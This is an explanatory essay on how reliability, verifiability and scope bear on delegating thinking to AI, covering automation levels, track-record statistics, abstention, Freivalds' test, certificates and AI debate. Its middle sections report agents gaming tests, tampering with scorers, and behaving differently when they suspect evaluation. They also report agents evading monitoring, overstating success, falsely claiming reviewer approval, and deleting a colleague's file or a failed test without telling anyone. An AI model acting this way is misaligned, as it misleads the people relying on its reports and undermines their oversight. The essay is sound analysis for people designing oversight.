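# Verifiability and scope as criteria for deciding which cognitive work to delegate to AI

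## What it means to hand thinking to an AI

Delegating cognitive work to an artificial intelligence (AI) means having it do thinking whose result a person or institution will rely on. The work can be as small as summarising a letter or as large as a task that would take an expert days. Whether a task is safe to delegate depends mainly on how reliable the AI is, how easily someone can check its output, and how narrow the task and the AI's authority are.

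Long before there were computers, people handed parts of their thinking to things outside their heads, a habit psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in their research review *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes a task's demands so that it takes less mental effort. Tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture counts, and so does setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In a slightly looser sense, the term covers using anything outside the head, from a notepad to a chatbot, to reduce mental work.

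How readily people offload depends partly on how hard the task would be without help and partly on what they believe about their own abilities. According to the review's key points, as reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, those beliefs can be mistaken, and people may then offload too much or too little. For example, someone who overrates their memory might not write down an appointment and then miss it. When offloading to an AI, people also have to estimate the AI's ability, and they can get that wrong too.

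Relying on outside help is not suspect in itself. As Temler (2026) points out in *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI*, patients rely on doctors and almost everybody relies on engineers. Temler distinguishes offloading, in which someone else does the thinking, from scaffolding, in which outside help enriches a person's own thinking. For example, a teacher provides scaffolding by commenting on a student's essay, but not by writing it for them.

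Delegation is narrower than offloading, and riskier. A phone reminder only stores a decision that its owner has already made. But a manager who asks an AI whether a contract exposes the firm to a lawsuit, and signs based on its answer, has let the AI form the judgement. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job and passing on the pieces, so somebody must be accountable for the outcome. Here, the manager remains accountable if the contract goes wrong.

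### Four arrangements

How much the manager has given away depends on what happens between the AI's output and its effects in the world. Four arrangements cover most cases:

1. The AI advises. A person reads what it offers, then decides and acts.
2. The AI drafts for approval. It produces the finished letter or block of code, and nothing happens until a person accepts it.
3. The AI acts unless stopped. It goes ahead while a person watches and can step in.
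4. The AI acts alone. Nobody looks before the effects arrive, and perhaps nobody looks afterwards.

Engineers were drawing distinctions of this sort well before chatbots. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. For deciding what to do, they also give a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

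A designer can automate each of the four functions to a different degree. For example, when a firm is deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract, an AI could collect the delivery records, estimate what late deliveries have cost, recommend ending the contract, and send the notice. The firm might leave the collecting and estimating entirely to the AI, treat its recommendation as advice, and forbid it to send anything.

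This firm's AI gathers the records on its own, so it would be misleading to say that it only advises. If it misses a letter in which the supplier explained the delays and offered compensation, the manager still makes the decision, but from an incomplete file with nothing to show that the letter is missing. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. Here, the manager used to read delivery records and now reads a summary of them. People also tend to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it raises no problem, instead of checking for themselves. This automation bias may give the AI more influence over the decision than the firm intended.

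Approval has a different weakness, which is the work it takes. Google's chief executive stated in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers had to approve all of it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, across 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Where firms used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. If reviewers respond to this pressure by approving changes unread, the AI is in effect acting alone, even though the firm's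 policy still calls for approval.

When an AI drafts work for approval, a person's inattention delays the work, but when the AI acts unless a person vetoes it, inattention lets both the work and its errors continue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, came from agents waiting on human input. Such delays make it tempting to switch from approval to a veto. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a version of this switch for scientific work, in which an automated research process runs ahead while people evaluate its results as they appear and intervene only if they find a problem. That may be sensible for research, because a bad result usually does little damage before somebody acts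 on it. But a veto is worth much less when an action takes a second and nobody can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues list making financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders as actions of this kind, and contrast them with drafting an email or flagging a database entry.

They also consider the extreme case of an AI that pursues whatever sub-goals it likes without checks or permissions. Such a system would need to be trusted with moral decisions, and they say people may never choose to allow that. Most cases of an AI acting alone are far more modest. A spam filter, for example, deletes messages on its own, but within very tight limits.

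### What “safe” means

Here, a delegation is safe when the expected harm from errors that nobody catches in time is acceptable. Expected harm is a long-run average that depends on how often the AI makes errors, what share of them get past any checks, and how much damage each uncaught error does.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding which tasks to delegate to an AI. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends a wrong dose in one case in a thousand, nobody checks the recommendations, and one wrong dose in ten kills the patient. Over 100,000 prescriptions, the AI makes 100 errors and ten patients die. Now suppose another AI writes spreadsheet formulas and gets one in five wrong, but an automatic test catches 99 of every 100 faulty formulas, and each one it misses wastes an hour of somebody's time. Over 100,000 formulas, the AI makes 20,000 errors, of which 200 get through, and 200 hours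 are wasted. The hospital should not use the dosing AI without checking its recommendations, even though that AI errs 200 times less often than the formula AI.

In the definition, an error caught "in time" is one that somebody finds before it does damage, so a mistake that an auditor discovers a year later may count as uncaught. What counts as "acceptable" depends on who bears the harm, whether they agreed to bear it, and what would happen otherwise, since unaided doctors prescribe wrong doses too. An average can also hide how harms are clustered. A hospital might reasonably take more trouble to prevent ten deaths on one afternoon than ten deaths spread over a year, even though the expected value is the same.

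A task that is safe to delegate may still not be worth delegating, for example if checking the AI's work takes longer than doing the task by hand.

Of the three conditions, reliability is how often, and in which cases, the AI's output is right for the task. Verifiability is how easily and how surely a given checker can tell a right output from a wrong one before relying on it. It depends on who is checking, since an accountant can check a tax return that the client could not. Scope is how wide a range of inputs, goals and actions the delegation covers.

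Two tasks show how widely cases can differ. In the first, a mathematician asks an AI to prove a theorem in a formal language that a computer can check. The checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules, so once the mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the AI's error rate hardly matters. The AI may fail fifty times before it succeeds, but the failures use only computing time. The scope is also narrow, because the AI works on one statement and produces a file that changes nothing until someone uses it.

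In the other, the director of a foundation asks an AI which of several research programmes to fund. The results will take years, and even then nobody will know what the rejected programmes would have found. Experts consulted in the meantime will probably disagree. The question also involves an open-ended range of considerations, so the AI can go wrong in many places. Tomašev and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast. They write that formal proofs permit “trustless” delegation, while open-ended research requires either a delegate who has earned a great deal of trust or expensive and laborious oversight.

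### Checking the output and checking the producer

If the director cannot tell good advice from bad by reading it, they can still examine the adviser. Carlsmith distinguishes “output-focused” from “process-focused” evaluation. Both are ways to find out whether an output has some property, such as whether a string theory textbook is broadly accurate and up to date. Output-focused evaluation means reading the textbook and trying to follow its claims. Process-focused evaluation means looking into how it was produced, including the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most readers of a string theory textbook cannot evaluate its claims themselves and rely on the process without thinking about it.

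In practice people mix the two, often without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who hears a long story from a suspect, Bob, about the night of the murder. The detective believes Bob partly because the story is consistent and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent one so detailed. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily invent it, so the same story would be much weaker evidence of his innocence.

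In his other example, a manager's code review may be thorough enough to find honest mistakes but still miss a bug that an employee deliberately hid. The review can still be adequate if the manager has separate grounds for believing that the employee isn't hiding anything. A check's catch rate, meaning the share of errors it detects, therefore depends both on the check and on who made the errors and why.

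Someone reviewing a human colleague's work often has good evidence that the colleague is mostly trying to do it well. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AIs. If so, reviewers have to inspect an AI's output more strictly than a colleague's.

Carlsmith treats checking an AI's work as a problem of generalisation, asking whether an AI that does well where people can grade its answers will also do well where they cannot. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They can train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and treat the result as some evidence about level three. Or they can use tools to look inside the system for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith acknowledges that the physics experiment could fail if the AI set out to mislead the researchers, because it could behave well on exactly the levels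 they can grade.

Knowing about the adviser matters more for some tasks than for others. A computer-checked proof is just as good if it comes from a system with a terrible record. The foundation director, however, has to judge the advice mostly by what is known about the adviser.

The volume of AI work is also making full inspection harder. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working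 week to read everything their agents produced.

Companies could hand agents the work of checking whether AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say that a leading proposal is to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. They argue that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

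## Reliability: what a track record does and does not show

A reliability figure means little without the task and the distribution of cases behind it, meaning how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose an AI that assesses insurance claims gets 99% of routine claims right and 70% of unusual ones. In a test where one claim in twenty is unusual, it scores almost 98%. At an insurer where two claims in five are unusual, the same AI gets only 87% right. It helps even more to know which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, because the insurer could then keep the unusual claims for its own staff.

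An AI is capable of a task if it can do it at all, but it may still fail on the next attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure capability and reliability separately, borrowing ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ran 15 models five times on the same tasks from two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

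An average score doesn't show this. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The steady agent always succeeds on the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance on every attempt at every task. Given five attempts at a task, the erratic agent will almost certainly succeed at least once, so it looks very capable, but it will succeed all five times only about 33% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score doesn't measure correctness. But a manager can learn which tasks to keep away from the steady agent, whereas the erratic one might fail at any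 task.

Calibration is separate from reliability. An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An AI that is right only 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in each answer is well calibrated but unreliable.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in their overall reliability score across 24 months of model releases. Scores improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and vary more in which one they use. The gap may be a different size for current models or other tasks, because the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.

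Grading errors can also distort a track record. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, accuracy rose and calibration improved, because the faulty keys had made confident, correct answers look overconfident.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI has handled n cases without a failure. If the cases are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. When n is large, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 cases without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

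That is a weak result for anything dangerous. The dosing AI imagined earlier, which recommends a wrong dose in one case in a thousand, would get through a 300-case test without an error 74% of the time. To show an error rate below one in a thousand, a hospital would need 3,000 error-free cases. If one error turned up among the 3,000, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, and the hospital would need about 1,700 more error-free cases to bring it back to 0.1%.

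A clean track record cannot practically show that failures are very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show that from a clean record alone, a system would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, which concerns how the system works and can be supported without a long record.

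### Errors over many steps

Agents increasingly take on jobs with many steps, and small error rates compound. If a process has 100 steps, each 99% reliable and all of them necessary, it succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For a 99% chance of success, each step has to be about 99.99% reliable, and by the 3/n rule, showing that level of reliability would take 30,000 steps without an error.

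The calculation assumes that errors occur independently at each step and that nobody fixes them. An agent that notices and fixes half of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, and it completes all 100 steps correctly about 61% of the time. Errors may also cluster. If an agent misreads its instructions on some jobs and gets everything wrong, but works almost perfectly on the others, more jobs will be free of errors than the formula predicts.

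For these reasons it is better to test whole jobs than single steps, but whole jobs take more resources to test, so there will be fewer tests. Three jobs of 100 steps each, all completed without error, count as only three trials and are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% per job.

### The case for relying without checking

Hardly anyone redoes a calculator's sums by hand, and it seems reasonable to treat an AI the same way if its record is good enough. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives a well-known philosophical argument for relying on sources one cannot check. Hardwig asks how people can rationally believe things they have no evidence of their own for, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. His answer is that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. This holds even if the layperson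 could not do the research, judge the expert's evidence or understand it. Hardwig admits that he lacks the mathematics to read the work behind his own belief in relativity.

He argues that if this kind of belief were irrational, a very large share of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would also end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. Asking around does not restore a person's independence either, because a patient who asks three doctors about a cardiologist is then relying on those three doctors as well.

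Hardwig makes the odder claim that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows the subject, not that what the expert says is true. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that laypeople depend on experts. The dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to delegate, since on either view it can be reasonable to act on the word of a source one cannot check.

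The argument carries over less clearly to AI. Hardwig's layperson trusts the expert because the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. His definition of an expert doesn't even require the expert to be right. The user of an AI often knows little about how it arrived at an answer and relies instead on its record of past answers. (The user of a calculator is better off, because its designers know why it works.) Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. For an AI's record, that is whoever marked the answers. So reliability is not an entirely independent criterion, because there is no record to rely on for a task where nobody ever finds out which answers were right. The foundation director choosing between research programmes is close to that position.

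A record of graded answers supports relying on the AI's next, ungraded answer only if the test cases resemble the real ones, the errors are independent, and the AI behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

### Different cases and shared errors

Test cases can differ from real ones in ways that a person would hardly notice. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions five times without changing the meaning. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a failed connection to a tool, but some did noticeably worse when the wording changed. A customer who asks to "end my plan" may therefore get worse service than one who asks to "cancel my subscription". Real conditions also change after the test, as firms move databases and rename fields, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests.

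An organisation can build a track record for AI on its own kind of work by planting cases to which it knows the answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) reports a small pilot of this method with ChatGPT, using a sound set of results from a chemistry experiment and five altered versions. When the user asked neutrally for an evaluation of the results, ChatGPT caught three of the five planted errors. It found the other two after the user wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. Five errors in one experiment are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the pilot does show that a tester who hints at a problem can record a higher rate than a student who suspects nothing would get.

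The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. If a tester produces 300 cases by lightly varying ten originals, and the AI treats all the variants of an original alike, the test contains about ten trials. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Errors also stop being independent once AIs can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents built on six models, on whether cheating to pass an automated check would spread. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

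Rejecting the cheats gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to a new task, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Testing one agent alone does not show a firm how fifty will behave in a team. Shared errors cause a similar problem when several AI-written studies serve as evidence that a new system is safe.

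### Whether an AI behaves the same under test

If an AI can tell tests from real work, it could behave well in tests and badly in real work, and then no number of clean tests would establish an upper limit on its failure rate in use. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a set of coding experiments, records runs in which the model Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation.

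Most of the available figures measure something slightly different, how often agents cheat. Researchers also call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets the result the test or instruction rewards without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file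 that another team was still using and filed no report.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The intervals around these rates are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of the best few models could easily change. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

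A high cheating rate counts heavily against an agent, because it cheated while people were measuring it. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may seldom cheat anywhere or may seldom cheat only in situations that look like tests. The tracker does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Cheating also inflates the track record. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking challenges and audited each attempt. Removing the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes similar exercises in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more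 or less than others. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Some of this cheating may come from misunderstood instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra is told that the test measures its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When the instructions specified that "your own ability" meant its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. Five games without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate as high as 45%, but that is still far below the 100% seen under the original instructions. The cheating rate therefore depends partly on how clearly the rules are written. This should not reassure users much, because their instructions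 are probably vaguer than a tester's.

There is less evidence from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overstatement of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in another 2% or so. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These rates are lower than many of Gray Swan's, but the tasks and definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents behave better or worse outside tests. A direct experiment would give an agent the same job with and without signs of being a test. Until someone has done that for a particular system, its test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in real work where there is an incentive to cheat and cheating is hard to notice.

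### Handing back the uncertain cases

An AI need not be right every time if it can abstain, which means identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong and returning them to a person. Researchers apply the same idea in oversight experiments by dividing cases between people and AI according to confidence.

Good calibration is not enough to ensure that an AI lowers its error rate by handing back the cases it is least confident about. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases, gets 100 wrong, and states 90% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. If it hands back 200 cases, they are in effect a random 200, and the 800 it keeps will contain about 80 errors. The error rate is still 10%, and someone has to do 200 cases by hand. Suppose instead that its 200 least confident answers include 80 of the 100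 errors. Handing those back leaves only 20 errors among the other 800, a rate of 2.5%.

Abstention depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AI can discriminate well even if its calibration is terrible. If it states 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, the 95% is far too high, but a user who knows this pattern from past results can send back every answer below 97%.

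Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect results, generally improved on τ-bench. It did not improve on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An organisation that looked only at calibration might trust any result above a confidence threshold, even though this did little to reduce errors.

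Pressing the AI for doubts may not help, because doubts are useful only if they fall mainly on wrong answers. In Lavinda's pilot, it also produced speculative objections to sound results. Abstention catches none of the errors that the AI reports as successes. In one of Zhang's sessions, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests, a claim that would have passed a threshold on stated confidence.

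## Verifiability: when checking costs less than doing

An agent that falsely reports success does little harm if someone can easily check the work itself. How much protection a check gives depends on four things: the resources it takes, its catch rate (the share of errors it detects), its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs it wrongly rejects), and the delay before its result is available.

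Suppose an AI reads the totals off a company's 1,000 invoices and gets 100 of them wrong. A clerk spends 30 seconds comparing each total with its invoice, which takes just over eight hours. The clerk catches 90 of the errors and queries 45 of the 900 correct totals, so the catch rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Waiting for suppliers to complain instead would cost almost nothing, but a supplier who was overpaid may keep quiet, and any complaints would arrive a month after the money has gone.

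False alarms become more of a nuisance as the AI improves. If it got only ten totals wrong, the same clerk would catch nine and query about 50 correct ones, so most of the queries would waste somebody's time. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on checking the output of theorem-proving software, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults, and ranks completeness as more important. That ranking is usually right for delegation too, because people rely on the errors a check misses, whereas a false alarm only requires a second look. Completeness is not enough by itself, though, since a check that rejects everything is complete but useless.

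All four quantities depend on the checker's expertise and equipment. An expert might check in an afternoon a proof that a novice would need years of study to follow. Anthropic asked a mathematician to look at 13 million lines of AI-written code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by that mathematician, recounts that an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and that the check went ahead only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

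### Freivalds' test

Multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers, is a task where checking is far cheaper than doing. To get one entry of the product AB, the schoolbook method multiplies a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adds up the results. If the matrices have n rows and n columns, that takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in all. Now suppose an AI returns a matrix C and reports that it equals AB. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without redoing the multiplication:

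1. Toss a coin n times to make a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, reject C. If they match, accept it or repeat with a new r.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only n² steps, and each round does this three times, so a round costs about 3n².

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the coin tosses give r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), while Cr = (22, 51), so the test rejects C. It also rejects C for r = (1, 1), where the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94). The other two possibilities, (1, 0) and (0, 0), leave out the column with the error, so C passes. One round therefore catches this error half the time.

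Each round of the test misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The i-th entry of A(Br) − Cr = Dr is s + d·rⱼ, where rⱼ is the j-th coin toss and s depends only on the other tosses. Once those are fixed, this entry is s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and at least one outcome of the toss exposes the error. The probability that k independent rounds all miss the error is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

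For n = 1,000, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million steps and miss an error less than once in a million times. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds cost only 0.6% as much as the multiplication. With exact arithmetic there are no false alarms, because a correct C passes for every r. (Computers that round their decimals need some tolerance in the comparison, which brings back a small risk of both kinds of mistake.)

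Ordinary spot checks are much less likely to catch an error. With the same amount of computation as one round at n = 1,000, a checker could recompute 3,000 of the million entries in C, which gives a 0.3% chance of finding a single wrong entry. Freivalds' test is more likely to find it because each round combines about half of the columns into one comparison, so an error anywhere has a good chance of showing up.

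The guarantee also holds no matter what produced C, because the bound covers every wrong matrix, including one that an adversary designed. The only condition is that the adversary cannot predict r. If the tester always used (1, 0), an AI could put anything in the second column without being detected. Carlsmith's manager, by contrast, has to know something about the employee, because the manager's code review catches honest mistakes but not hidden ones.

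### Certificates and interactive proofs

Freivalds' test needs only the AI's answer. For other tasks, the AI can also supply a certificate, or witness, which is extra information that makes its answer easy to check. For example, a school might want to know whether it can fit 200 exams into ten days without any pupil having two at once. If the AI finds a timetable, the timetable is the certificate, and a simple program can check it pupil by pupil. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions like this one, where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size.

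A negative answer can be much harder to check. If the AI answers that no timetable exists, nobody knows a general way to give a short, checkable proof of that. A firm that asks an AI to look for security flaws in its software has the same problem. It can confirm a reported flaw by triggering it, but it has nothing to test if the AI reports no flaws.

The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a very good certificate. The conjecture, which goes back to 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space around each point, and wherever it isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible as a whole, so it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026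 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that breaks this rule:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check by hand that the three points map to the same place. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

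Finding the map was hard. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that around 1,300 coefficients must cancel for a map of this degree to have a constant determinant, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute force was therefore very unlikely to find it. But checking the map was so easy that Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) dated their computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the day of the announcement. Tao and others worked out only afterwards why such a map exists.

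When there is no short certificate, a checker can sometimes still confirm a claim by asking questions. For example, suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look the same to them, and a friend says one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend will always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

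This is an interactive proof, and the colour-blind person ends up confident of something they cannot see. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker limited to polynomial time can use interactive proofs to settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory and no time limit. PSPACE includes NP and seems to be far larger.

### Debate

Interactive proofs of that kind work on questions in exact mathematical form. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version for human judges and ordinary language. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

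One example is counting the primes up to a million, of which there are 78,498. Suppose one AI, Alice, says there are 78,499. The other, Bob, makes her split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge can catch the error by checking the addition and testing that one number, without counting all the primes up to a million.

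Irving and colleagues show that a judge with polynomial time can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge also needs to read very little. In their setup, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks only that step. For a computation built from m simple logical operations, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million operations.

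These theorems assume that the judge gets the small final question right. Irving and colleagues worried that people might favour whichever side agreed with what they already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in experiments where 507 human judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve.

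That is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a check that gets about two in five judgements wrong is a poor basis for delegation. The debates were short and nobody had trained the models for them, so training might help. The debates did not reliably help weaker AI models that acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

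Debate's main obstacle, even with a perfect judge, is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano found this when they ran debates between people, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem. The primes example avoids this problem because Bob can count the primes himself and find the half that Alice got wrong.

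Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no such factors picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater can prove that one of the claims is false, but could not reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a debate, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. In physics questions, however, they found dishonest arguments they could not tell apart from honest ones. A judge who inspects one step will find it correct every time in the honest argument and almost every time in the dishonest one.

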